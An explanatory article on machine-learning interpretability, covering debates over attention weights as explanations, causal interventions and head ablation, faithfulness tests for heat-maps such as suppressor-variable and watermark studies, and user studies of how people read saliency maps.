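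Next, they trained a complete adversarial model, *a*, to imitate the predictions of the original model, *b*, with different attention weights. For each text, training minimized

TVD(*ŷ*ₐ, *ŷ*_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

TVD measures the difference between the predictions, KL measures the difference between the weights, and λ sets how much the second difference counts. The adversaries matched the original model's F1 scores on all four remaining datasets. Their weights differed from the originals by an average of 0.41 to 0.51, on a scale where 0.69 means no overlap. This confirmed that alternative weights exist, but for the same difference in weights, the predictions changed more than in Jain and Wallace's search.

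Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. If the adversarial weights were as good as the originals, the network should have performed equally well with either set. The table lists the F1 scores.

| Dataset | Original model, learned weights | Original model, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, original model's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
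|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The adversary's weights were much less useful on every dataset except Anemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that trained attention captures something meaningful about how words relate to labels. But in the film review, a high weight on "disappointed" would help almost any network, even if "Iran" had caused the original model's prediction.

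Training an adversary also tests something different from Jain and Wallace's experiment. The adversary is a separate model with its own hidden states, so its attention weights and the original model's could each accurately describe the model they came from. Shuffling the weights within one model tests more directly what they do in that model.

Later work found that adversaries are harder to train for some tasks than for others. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the method on question answering and sentence inference, but the method did not produce different weights for either task. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that their adversaries should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account from attention. The remaining dispute was mostly about whether an explanation has to be unique.

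### The argument that attention cannot explain causes

Grimsley and colleagues questioned whether any of these experiments could reveal causes. They applied the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, in which a causal explanation must show how the outcome would have differed if the factors it cites had been different. The evidence must come from surgical interventions, which hold other relevant variables constant.

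Grimsley and colleagues illustrate the requirement with two diagrams. In the first, A affects C both directly and through B, so a researcher studying A's direct effect has to hold B constant. In the second, D affects H only through other variables. Holding all of those constant would prevent D from affecting H, so they conclude that no surgical intervention can explain the relationship.

They consider attention a similar case. It is the last part of a large system, and its effect depends on the layers before it, which the 2019 experiments did not fully control. They conclude that attention weights alone cannot provide causal explanations, and call the apparently causal stories people draw from them "causal fake news".

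They recommend three kinds of non-causal explanation instead:

- A **mathematical explanation** derives the outcome from a mathematical fact. For example, the layout of the bridges of Königsberg, drawn as a graph, explains why nobody could cross each of them exactly once in a single walk.
- A **structural model explanation** uses a scientific or mathematical model of a system, together with a justification for applying it to the real one.
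- A **minimal-model explanation** shows why the differences between several systems do not matter to the behaviour they share.

Grimsley and colleagues give no worked example of any of these for a text classifier. They acknowledge that most theories of explanation need separate statements or causes that a person can grasp, and these are not easy to find in deep networks. Their proposal therefore leaves much of the original difficulty unresolved.

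### Whether an intervention on attention can be surgical

The second diagram is not an obstacle on Woodward's account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions, from work by Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, for an intervention on X to test its effect on Y:

1. The intervention alone determines the value of X.
2. It does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
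3. Nothing that causes the intervention affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. All other causes of Y keep their values, except those on the path from the intervention through X to Y.

The exception in the last condition covers the variables between D and H. Someone testing whether a switch lights a lamp does not have to hold the current constant. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* gives the stricter definition of a *direct* cause, which requires holding every other variable fixed. By that definition, D is not a direct cause of H, but it can still be a cause.

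Neural networks are unusually well suited to such interventions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a network as a series of equations, *H*₁ = *f*₁(*X*), *H*₂ = *f*₂(*H*₁), *Y* = *f*₃(*H*₂). A researcher can replace a value in *H*₂ without changing *H*₁, and the same input and intervention always produce the same output. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) treats the network's computation graph as its causal graph, in which intervening on a variable cuts the links leading into it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that good interventions are modular, so changing two different variables in either order gives the same result.

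Jain and Wallace's shuffling meets the four conditions if X is the whole set of weights. The computer chose the new order at random, the hidden states stayed fixed, and only the weighted sum and the output could change. The first condition requires detaching the weights from the layer that computes them, so the objection that Jain and Wallace did this does not count against the intervention. The objection does weaken the case for treating the adversarial weights as an equally good explanation, since the model might never produce them. Jain and Wallace mention this limitation.

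Changing a single weight is less straightforward. Serrano and Smith set one weight to zero and rescaled the rest, which made every other hidden state count for more, so they did not isolate the effect of that weight. Without rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink in a way that never happened in training, and the model's response might not reflect its normal behavior.

In principle, the causal chain from attention to output can be traced in full. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues say that, in an obvious sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a model. The Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* makes a similar point but adds that walking through the operations doesn't tell anyone whether a model is safe to use or treats all groups fairly. Grimsley and colleagues make a stronger argument when they say that nobody can follow so many variables,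 but this limit on human understanding doesn't show that attention has no causal role.

### Hidden states and words

A surgical intervention on attention shows the effect of weighting the hidden states differently, which is not the same as the importance of the words displayed above them. Because the model adds up the weighted hidden states,

θ · *h*_α = Σ αₜ(θ · *h*ₜ)

Each term θ · *h*ₜ is the score that one hidden state would produce by itself. If all the hidden states have the same score, *c*, the total is *c* whatever the weights are, since they add up to 1.

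Suppose the encoder spreads the effect of "Iran" across the whole film review, so that each of its 13 hidden states scores −2. The model labels the review negative whether attention favours "disappointed", "Iran" or "the". If replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" changes every score to +1, the label becomes positive. The attention weights have no effect on the label, which depends on that one word. An attention heat-map that emphasised "disappointed" would point to the wrong cause, and one that emphasised "Iran" would identify the right one only by chance.

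This is an extreme case, but it gives a mathematical explanation, of the kind Grimsley and colleagues recommend, for why very different weights can produce the same output. Partial mixing also makes the heat-map unreliable. Wiegreffe and Pinter give the example of a hidden state under the word "movie" that comes 80% from "movie" and 20% from "the" and "good", so a high weight there doesn't mean that only "movie" matters.

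The experiments support the same diagnosis. Serrano and Smith also tested models without an encoder, in which the hidden states did not mix information from different words. In these models, they had to remove a much smaller share of the items to change a decision, and attention weights identified the important items about as well as gradients did, or better.

*Order in the Court* (2021) lists proposed repairs such as sparser weights, guided training and accounting for the size of the vectors that the weights multiply, since a large weight on a tiny vector contributes little. It also cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why anyone needs attention to be faithful when saliency methods already exist. Their objection is reasonable for questions about input words, because gradients and occlusion can cover the encoder too.

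### Interventions on attention heads

The 2019 experiments mostly used a single attention layer on top of an encoder. Modern language models are *transformers*, which have many layers, each with several attention *heads*. Every head computes its own weights between the words, and later layers process the mixtures that earlier ones produce. Millière and Buckner consider pictures of these weights "thoroughly insufficient" for strong conclusions about how information flows through the network.

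Researchers have therefore turned to changing the heads themselves. In the simplest method, *ablation*, they replace a head's output with zero or with its average over a dataset and measure how the model's behaviour changes. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review this work in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* and conclude that some heads have specialized functions, while many others are redundant.

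The best-known specialized heads are *induction heads*, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head matches the second "cat" to the first, attends to the word after the first, and makes "sat" more likely to come next. Researchers understand the role of the attention weights here because they know what information the head selects and how it uses that information. According to Kadem and Zheng, removing induction heads impairs a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt but leaves other abilities intact. They also describe a 2025 study by Basile and colleagues, in which reversing the output of heads associated with colour made a model leave colours out of its image descriptions.

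These results contradict the claim that deep networks cannot be explained causally by manipulating their parts. They are stronger evidence that a head affects a certain behaviour than that researchers have fully described what the head does. Kadem and Zheng note that one head may take part in several unrelated functions, so removing it disrupts all of them. Setting its output to zero can also put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and the resulting errors may be poor evidence of what the head usually does.

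A small effect from ablating a head is also hard to interpret, because the rest of the network can compensate for the loss. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, the amount of compensation varies by input. Some backup heads become active only when researchers disable other heads. A head that seems redundant in an experiment may therefore have contributed to the original decision.

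It is also uncertain how far the findings extend to the largest models. Kadem and Zheng say that studies often use smaller models such as BERT and GPT-2 because testing every head in a frontier model would take too much computing power. A head's importance can also change with the task and the performance measure.

Even a clean ablation shows only that a decision depended on an attention head, not which word the head's information came from. To link the decision to a word, researchers must also change the word, as in activation patching, which copies internal values from a run on one input into a run on another.

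## Tests of whether heat-maps reflect the model

Changing an input and running the model again is also a common way to test heat-maps. A test needs a standard of correctness, and most heat-map methods come without one. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, point out that the paper introducing LIME never defined which features it ought to mark, so the algorithm became its own definition of importance. Testers therefore have to supply the missing definition themselves. Three kinds of test are common:

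- A **deletion test** assumes that a feature is important if removing it makes the model's predictions worse.
- A **randomization test** assumes only that a heat-map should change when the model's weights change.
- A **planted-feature test** uses data in which researchers have decided which features carry information about the label, and assumes that the heat-map should favour those features.

In the terms of Joshi and colleagues, the tests have different estimands, so a heat-map can pass one and fail another without contradiction.

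### Deletion tests

*Pixel flipping*, the best-known deletion test for images, removes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the model's performance falls. A larger fall counts as evidence that the heat-map reflects the model.

Some tests delete one word and compare the change in the model's output with the word's score. This gives the scores a clear causal meaning, but occlusion passes automatically because it defines its scores in nearly the same way. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) remark in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that one can regard such tests as explanation methods in their own right.

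The result also depends on how many features the test deletes at once. In the OR model, either "Iran" or "disappointed" is enough for a negative label, and each word has a Shapley score of 0.5. Deleting only one word leaves the label unchanged, so the test counts against these scores, but it supports them if both words are deleted, because the label then changes.

### The impossibility theorem

Heat-maps would be more useful if they could predict the effect of a change without another run of the model. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know if a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that Shapley values and integrated gradients can be no better than random guessing for such questions. The theorem has four main assumptions:

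- The method is complete: its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline.
- The method is linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The feature can take a range of values around its present one, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The possible models include functions made of straight segments, which ordinary neural networks can represent.

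Suppose a model whose only feature is income gives an approval score of 0.7 at an income of 50 and 0.2 at the baseline income of 0. Completeness requires income's attribution to equal the difference, 0.5. But the approval score might still be rising at 50, or it might have peaked at 45 and be falling. The heat-map is the same in both cases because it depends only on the outputs at 0 and 50. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model has both.

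The formal result concerns a user who has to decide between two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", from the scores alone. Let specificity be the user's lowest success rate on any model of the first kind, and sensitivity the lowest on any model of the second kind. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "rising" gives 1 and 0. No rule based on the scores can beat this trade-off.

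These are worst-case rates, so the theorem does not show that heat-maps fail on typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues also examined average cases. For the simple models *f*(*x*) = *axⁿ* − *x*, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution, they proved that under certain conditions the sign of the score gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The image experiments scored single pixels, so they are weaker evidence about larger regions.

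*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising, arguing that it shows only that linear scores cannot capture highly complex models. This seems unfair, because the income example needs only a line with one bend. *Sum-of-Parts* has its own impossibility result for very simple functions of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

The theorem leaves several options open. All the methods that Bilodeau and colleagues tested recover the effect of a change if the model is linear, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Users can also run the model on altered inputs. Suppose that the output changes by at most *L* per unit of a feature, and that a user tries *n* random changes of up to δ. The chance of detecting an effect of size ε is then at least

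1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

with no false alarms. If *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 for ten features. For a question about one word or one income, asking the model directly is cheap.

### Suppressor variables

A score can correctly describe a model's use of a feature and still mislead people about the data. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also depends on age, so a model may need the patient's age to predict the disease from the reading.

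In an invented example, let *z* be 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, and let η be 1 for older patients and −1 for younger ones. The four combinations of health and age group are equally common. The model receives blood pressure relative to the average, *x*₁ = *z* + η, and age, *x*₂ = η. It computes *f* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which equals *z*, so it is always right. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses an example of the same form.

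| Patient | Blood pressure, *x*₁ | Age, *x*₂ | Output, *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, older | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ill, younger | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Healthy, older | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Healthy, younger | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Half the patients in each age group are ill, so age alone is useless for prediction. Blood pressure alone allows at most 75% accuracy, because a reading of 0 is ambiguous. Using both features allows 100%. Age is a *suppressor variable*, which means it has no statistical association with the target, but the model can use it to remove irrelevant variation from another feature.

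The gradient is (1, −1), which gives the two features equal weight. For the ill younger patient, with a baseline of (0, 0), occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all assign 0 to blood pressure and 1 to age. A deletion test also indicates that age is important, because setting age to 0 for every patient lowers accuracy from 100% to 75% if the model guesses when its output is 0.

Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a similar problem with continuous, correlated noise. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients, pixel flipping and both interventional and conditional SHAP gave the suppressor a nonzero score. Keeping only the top-scoring features would not reliably exclude the suppressor, because its weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

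A few methods did give the suppressor a score of exactly zero. One of them, Pattern, measures the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the patient example, the products of age and output are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which average to zero. Pattern can detect the suppressor because it uses the statistics of the data as well as the model.

### Whether a suppressor should score high

Haufe, Wilming and their colleagues hold that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target:

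*x*ⱼ is important ⇒ *x*ⱼ and *y* are not independent

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) used this definition to build a planted-feature test, on which many popular methods performed poorly. The main argument for the definition is that people already read heat-maps this way. A doctor who sees a high score for age will probably conclude that older patients are more at risk. In hiring, a high score for sex does not show whether the model favours men or uses sex to remove an irrelevant difference from another measurement.

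The counterargument is that a faithful explanation should describe the model, and this model does use age. Changing the ill younger patient's age from −1 to 1 in the program changes the output from "ill" to "healthy". Haufe and colleagues object that in such cases a real change in a suppressor such as age would not affect the output. If the patient grew older, blood pressure would rise too, and the two changes would cancel out. Both statements are true because editing the program's input changes age alone, while a real change in the patient also changes blood pressure.

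The definition also excludes features that are informative only in combination. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring each feature's own association with the target is therefore not enough. For instance, suppose a label is 1 when exactly one of two words is present, and each word independently appears in half the texts. Neither word alone is associated with the label, but the two together determine it, so an explanation that scored both at zero would not account for the decision.

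Haufe and colleagues concede that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses. This largely resolves the dispute. A high score for age is correct as a claim that the output depends on age, but incorrect as a claim that age is evidence of the disease.

### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) set a much lower standard in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and checked whether the heat-maps changed. They also compared heat-maps from models trained on correct labels with those from models trained on shuffled labels.

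Gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which scores regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on their way back through the network, failed the weight test because its heat-maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. The heat-maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues kept the minus signs. When they ignored the signs, the heat-maps before and after randomization looked alike and had similar pixel rankings, but the correlation between the rankings fell to zero almost immediately when they kept the signs. Integrated gradients multiplies averaged gradients by the input, so the outline of a bird can remain visible whatever the model has learned. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with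 image and text classification* (2021) found that results also depend on how researchers randomize the weights and measure similarity.

Failing this test is more informative than passing it. A method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass because it would produce a different picture for every model, but nobody could learn anything from those pictures.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends random networks as a standard comparison for all interpretability methods. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. Similarly, a result from a trained network means little if the method finds something equally strong in a random one.

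### A watermark on cats and dogs

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a heat-map highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, and concluded that the classifier was using the watermark as a shortcut. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a heat-map would highlight a watermark even if the classifier was not using it.

The experiment used three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the class-linked version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a pale, translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of the pictures of each animal had it, and in the last version none did. Twenty-five small convolutional networks were trained on each version. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. Guessing would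 give 0.5.

| Training pictures | Class-linked test | Balanced test | No-watermark test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The class-linked models relied on the watermark, since they did much worse when it no longer indicated a dog. The balanced models performed equally well on all three tests.

Clark and colleagues then made heat-maps of every test picture with and without the watermark. They used integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values), deconvolution (a close relative of guided backpropagation) and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes relevance scores backwards from the output to the pixels. They divided the average absolute score in the watermark's area by the average for the whole picture. This ratio was about 1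 without the watermark and about 2 with it, regardless of which pictures the model had trained on.

The next table shows how much of the variation in this ratio each factor explained (R², where 1 would be all of it).

| Method | Watermark present or absent | Class-linked or balanced training | All three kinds of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
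| Gradient SHAP | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| LRP-ε | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| LRP-αβ | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The heat-maps thus differed little between models that relied on the watermark and models that had learned to work without it. The R² values are small partly because the watermark had a large effect, but training still explained only about 5% to 10% of the variation that the watermark did not.

Including the models that had never seen a watermark raises the figures because their heat-maps gave the watermark the most importance. The increase is therefore not evidence that heat-maps can find shortcuts.

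Clark and colleagues conclude that the main influence on the scores was salience, meaning how much the watermark stood out. A simple edge detector also gave the watermark's area higher values. They then repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that high numbers meant dark pixels instead of bright ones. The models classified about equally well, but the watermark now lowered the importance of its area for Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, and for integrated gradients in two of the three kinds of training. This is probably because Gradient SHAP and integrated gradients multiply the gradient by a pixel's distance from the baseline. With a baseline of zero, this favours bright pixels under the original encoding and dark pixels under the inverted one.

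A second study used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and linked each picture's overall brightness to its class. AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when the link was removed. Four of the methods gave brightness more importance in brighter pictures, regardless of how the model had been trained. Deconvolution did better, responding to changes in brightness only when the model had learned to use them.

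There is strong evidence that these heat-maps are a poor way to find shortcuts, but weaker evidence that they do not reflect the model. A balanced model might use the watermark as a suppressor, to correct for its effect on the part of the animal underneath. The watermark might also disrupt a model trained without watermarks, and the AUROC of those models did fall from 0.90 to 0.85 on the class-linked test. High heat-map scores for the watermark could be accurate in both cases. Comparing each model's outputs for the same picture with and without the watermark would show how much the watermark affected the model.

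Clark and colleagues also used absolute values, because they wanted to measure importance overall, not for one class. This discards the signs, the part of integrated gradients that changed most in the randomization test. If the watermark consistently pushed class-linked models towards "dog" but pushed the others in either direction, the two groups' absolute scores could look alike. The study also left out occlusion, LIME and plain gradients, used default settings, and covered only one type of small image network.

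### Shapley values inside a language model

Measuring each feature's effect separately gives a more direct standard. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, from October 2026, did this inside GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The researchers extracted 32,768 features from one layer using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal values as many features, most of them inactive at any time. They trained a linear probe and a small neural network to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from these features, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the predictions.

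To measure causal effects, the researchers strengthened one feature at a time and recorded the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. Across 116 features, the size of the SHAP scores correlated with the size of the effects at 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.28 for the neural one. The sign of the scores did not predict the direction of the effects (correlations of −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically significant).

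For the neural probe, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. The methods therefore agreed with each other much more than with the measured effects. The weak positive results were also fragile, because when the researchers repeated the analysis on ten random samples of 20 features, none of the 150 tests remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

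They also ablated features by setting them to zero in 100 individual sentences. Among features active in a sentence, that sentence's SHAP scores for the two probes had correlations of 0.20 and 0.08 with the size of the ablation's effect, and 0.14 and 0.09 with its direction. Scores averaged over many sentences correlated more strongly with size (0.29 and 0.37) but tended to give the wrong direction (−0.31 and −0.44).

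Finally, the researchers changed the sentiment of sentences. When they added a short clause containing a sentiment word, SHAP identified the features whose activity had changed with an AUROC of 0.792. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.520, close to guessing. The deletions did affect GPT-2, whose preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. The researchers suggest that a deletion causes small changes in many features, which are harder to detect than a large change in a few.

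A probe may rely on features that GPT-2 does not use to choose its next word, so these results do not show that the SHAP values were miscalculated. The Shapley values for the linear probe were exact, and they still predicted GPT-2's behaviour poorly. The findings cover one small model, one layer and one task, so they do not establish how well SHAP would work on larger language models.

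## How people read heat-maps

A heat-map could pass all of these tests and still mislead people, because its effect depends on what they conclude from it. Someone who sees a select-predict highlight may suppose that the selector summarized the text. That belief is either true or false, because it is about a specific part of the model whose role in the decision is known.

Someone reading a heat-map from LIME or integrated gradients might conclude that a film's subject counted against it more than its length did in the model's decision. But researchers have not agreed on any underlying process that would make this conclusion right or wrong.

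### Two partial readings

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest two partial solutions, a cut-off and comparisons between pairs of words. A heat-map with a cut-off corresponds to two of their eight claims about highlights, that the marked text supports the decision and that it was marked after the decision was made.

The claim about timing holds because the software always runs after the model. The claim about support depends on how the software displays the scores. In the classifier that adds up word scores, "Interesting" scores +2, "disappointed" −1 and "Iran" −3, so the review is labelled negative. Many heat-maps show the size of a score without its sign. With a cut-off of 1.5, such a heat-map would mark both "Interesting" and "Iran" as evidence for the negative label, although "Interesting" counted against it.

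The choice of cut-off also changes which words make up the explanation, and nothing about the model makes one cut-off the right choice. For the illustrative heat-map at the start, a cut-off of 0.7 leaves only "Iran", 0.5 adds "disappointed", and 0.25 adds "only" and "short".

Comparing the review's 13 words two at a time gives 78 comparisons. This keeps the ranking and drops the exact amounts, which few readers could interpret. But the claim that "Iran" mattered more than "disappointed" still needs a test. If one deletes each word separately, "Iran" changes the total by 3 and "disappointed" by 1, so the claim is true. If one instead replaces "disappointed" with "delighted", and "delighted" scores +3, the total changes by 4, so "disappointed" mattered more.

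### What readers have to fill in

Jacovi and colleagues approached the problem from the reader's side, by asking what people need to know before any behaviour makes sense to them. They drew on psychological research into *folk concepts of behaviour*, the categories that people ordinarily use to explain what others do. Their running example is a self-driving car that drives at 50 km/h past a 20 km/h sign, hits a bump and crashes into a wall. Debris on the camera had made the software misread the sign. An explanation of the crash can have four components:

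- The **internal representation** is how the actor takes the situation to be. The software took the speed limit to be 50 km/h.
- **Representation causes** are the things in the world that produced this representation, namely the sign, the camera and the debris.
- **External causes** affected the outcome without affecting the representation. The software would have misread the sign with or without the bump, but the car would not have crashed.
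- The **contrast case** is a similar situation in which one of the causes is different. Last week the camera was clean, and the car drove down the same road at 20 km/h.

Feature attribution identifies the representation causes, the parts of the input that led to the model's representation of it. For text, it usually leaves out both the representation itself and the contrast case. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with a restaurant review, "Best Mexican I've ever had!", which a classifier labels positive. The explanation highlights "Mexican". Readers will probably infer that a different word there would have changed how the model represented the review, and so might have changed the label. They still have to guess how the model represents "Mexican" and which other words would make a difference. One reader might think of a country and imagine "Best Indian I've ever had!", while another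 might think of a kind of food and imagine "Best fish I've ever had!"

The guess can matter a great deal. The table shows invented scores for "positive" from two classifiers.

| Review | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Best Mexican I've ever had! | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Best (blank) I've ever had! | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Best Indian I've ever had! | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Best fish I've ever had! | 0.94 | 0.72 |

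Occlusion gives "Mexican" a score of 0.25 for both classifiers. But classifier A rates the same praise lower when the restaurant is Indian, and classifier B does not. A review site would urgently want to know this. The score is accurate for both classifiers, but a reader who guesses the wrong contrast case will still misunderstand the model.

Methods that detect concepts inside a network have the opposite gap. They may show that the network represents "whiskers" in a picture of a cat, but not what in the picture caused this. Readers will naturally assume it was the cat's whiskers, but the network may have misclassified long blades of grass as whiskers.

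Jacovi and colleagues worked through these cases with imagined readers, so their framework identifies where misunderstandings could arise. Experiments are needed to test whether they do.

### Ratings of random heat-maps

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested the more basic question of whether people take in the scores themselves. They showed 50 crowdworkers the same 150 short sentences from online reviews, with shades of red that supposedly indicated how important each word was to a model that judged sentiment. Participants rated the importance to the model of one randomly chosen word per sentence, from 1 to 7, producing 7,500 ratings.

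The colours were in fact random, and different for each participant. Important-looking words were therefore no more likely to be dark than "the" or a comma, so the researchers could separate the effect of colour from the effect of the words. They fitted a statistical model that let the effect of each factor follow a curve and accounted for differences between participants.

Colour had by far the largest effect, so people did mostly respond to the scores. But several other factors also had statistically significant effects.

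| Factor | Effect on the rating, apart from the word's colour |
|---|---|
| Length of the word | Rises up to about eight characters, then falls |
| Length of the sentence | Lower in longer sentences |
| Sentiment of the word | Higher for strongly positive or negative words |
| Rank of the word's colour | Lower if other words in the sentence are darker |
| Position in the experiment | Higher for sentences shown later |

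Schuff and colleagues attribute the initial rise with word length to the larger coloured area behind a longer word. They think the sentiment effect arose because participants partly answered the easier question of which words they would have relied on themselves. The written comments support this. One participant rated a red full stop 3 because they were unsure why a full stop would be important.

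Another reader said of a surname shaded pale that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name". This is a purely social attribution, because the colour came from a random number, not from any decision by a model.

A second study repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, using longer sentences and a fact-checking task. Word length, sentence length and position in the experiment again affected ratings. Colour rank had no significant effect, but capitalization, grammatical role and the word's place in the sentence did. A third study, with 60 new participants, used integrated gradients from a real sentiment model. Word length and colour rank again affected ratings, as did how common the word was. Of these factors, only word length influenced ratings in all three studies.

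Not all of these effects are mistakes. Schuff and colleagues deliberately did not define a correct rating, and their question did not define "important". The effects of rank and sentence length suggest that people judge a colour against the other colours in the sentence. This is close to the reading in pairs, and it's a sensible way to use an unexplained scale. The effect of word length is harder to justify, because "restaurant" isn't more important than "bad" for having more letters, however one reads the heat-map.

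The third study also tested two fixes. One replaced the colours with a bar chart, drawn apart from the text, so that longer words no longer had larger coloured areas. The other used the results of the first study to predict which words people would underrate or overrate, then darkened or lightened them to compensate. The bars eliminated the effect of word length. The corrected colours eliminated the drift over the course of the experiment, but made word length distort ratings in a new way. Most of the other effects remained with both displays. Schuff and colleagues suspect that biases from readers' own opinions vary too much between people for one correction to work for everyone.

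### Captions on pictures of cabs

People can also perceive a heat-map accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion about the model. The developers of TCAV, a method that measures how much a network relies on concepts such as "striped", examined this with pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written across it. They trained one network on pictures whose captions always named the object, and another on pictures whose captions were random words. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out what each relied on. For cabs, accuracy showed that both networks relied more on the object than on the caption.

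Fifty crowdworkers then looked at heat-maps from these networks, made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They rated how important the object and the caption had been, each on a ten-point scale. Using the heat-maps, they reached the right answer only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the cab network with correct captions, people thought the caption had mattered more. They were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right.

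This experiment cannot show whether people misread the heat-maps or the heat-maps themselves were poor. Clark and colleagues' watermark study suggests that the heat-maps may have emphasized the captions whether or not the network used them. In that case, people described the heat-maps correctly and were wrong only about the model. Either way, the finding about confidence is worrying because it means that readers did not sense that they had been misled.

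### Predicting what a model will do

Heat-maps sometimes help people predict what a network will do. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) asked 64 people to predict whether an image network would recognize the cat or horse in a new picture. For each of 14 pictures, participants saw 12 similar ones and the network's results for them. Half the participants also saw heat-maps of these examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. This group predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without heat-maps (*p* = 0.045).

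The difference amounts to less than one extra correct answer per person. The heat-maps did draw attention to details they highlighted, such as parts of an animal. Alqaraawi and colleagues could not determine whether this made people pay less attention to properties that heat-maps do not usually mark.

Signed scores in tables seem to help more. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) studied how people predict the output of models that classify rows of data, for example whether a wine is high or low quality given its alcohol, acidity and three other attributes. One version of the explanation used signed bars to show whether each attribute counted for or against the prediction. Another showed bars only for the attributes that counted in favour.

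Twenty students first thought aloud while they used these explanations. With signed bars, they all ended up doing roughly the same thing, which was to add up the bars on each side. With unsigned bars, their strategies varied:

- Some recalled earlier wines with similar values for the attributes that had the longest bars.
- Some guessed the missing sign of each bar from experience, then added the bars up.
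- Some looked for patterns in the bars alone and ignored the attributes' actual values, so that they treated a long bar for acidity as if it meant that the wine was acidic.
- Some gave up on the bars and went back to a few attributes that had seemed informative before.

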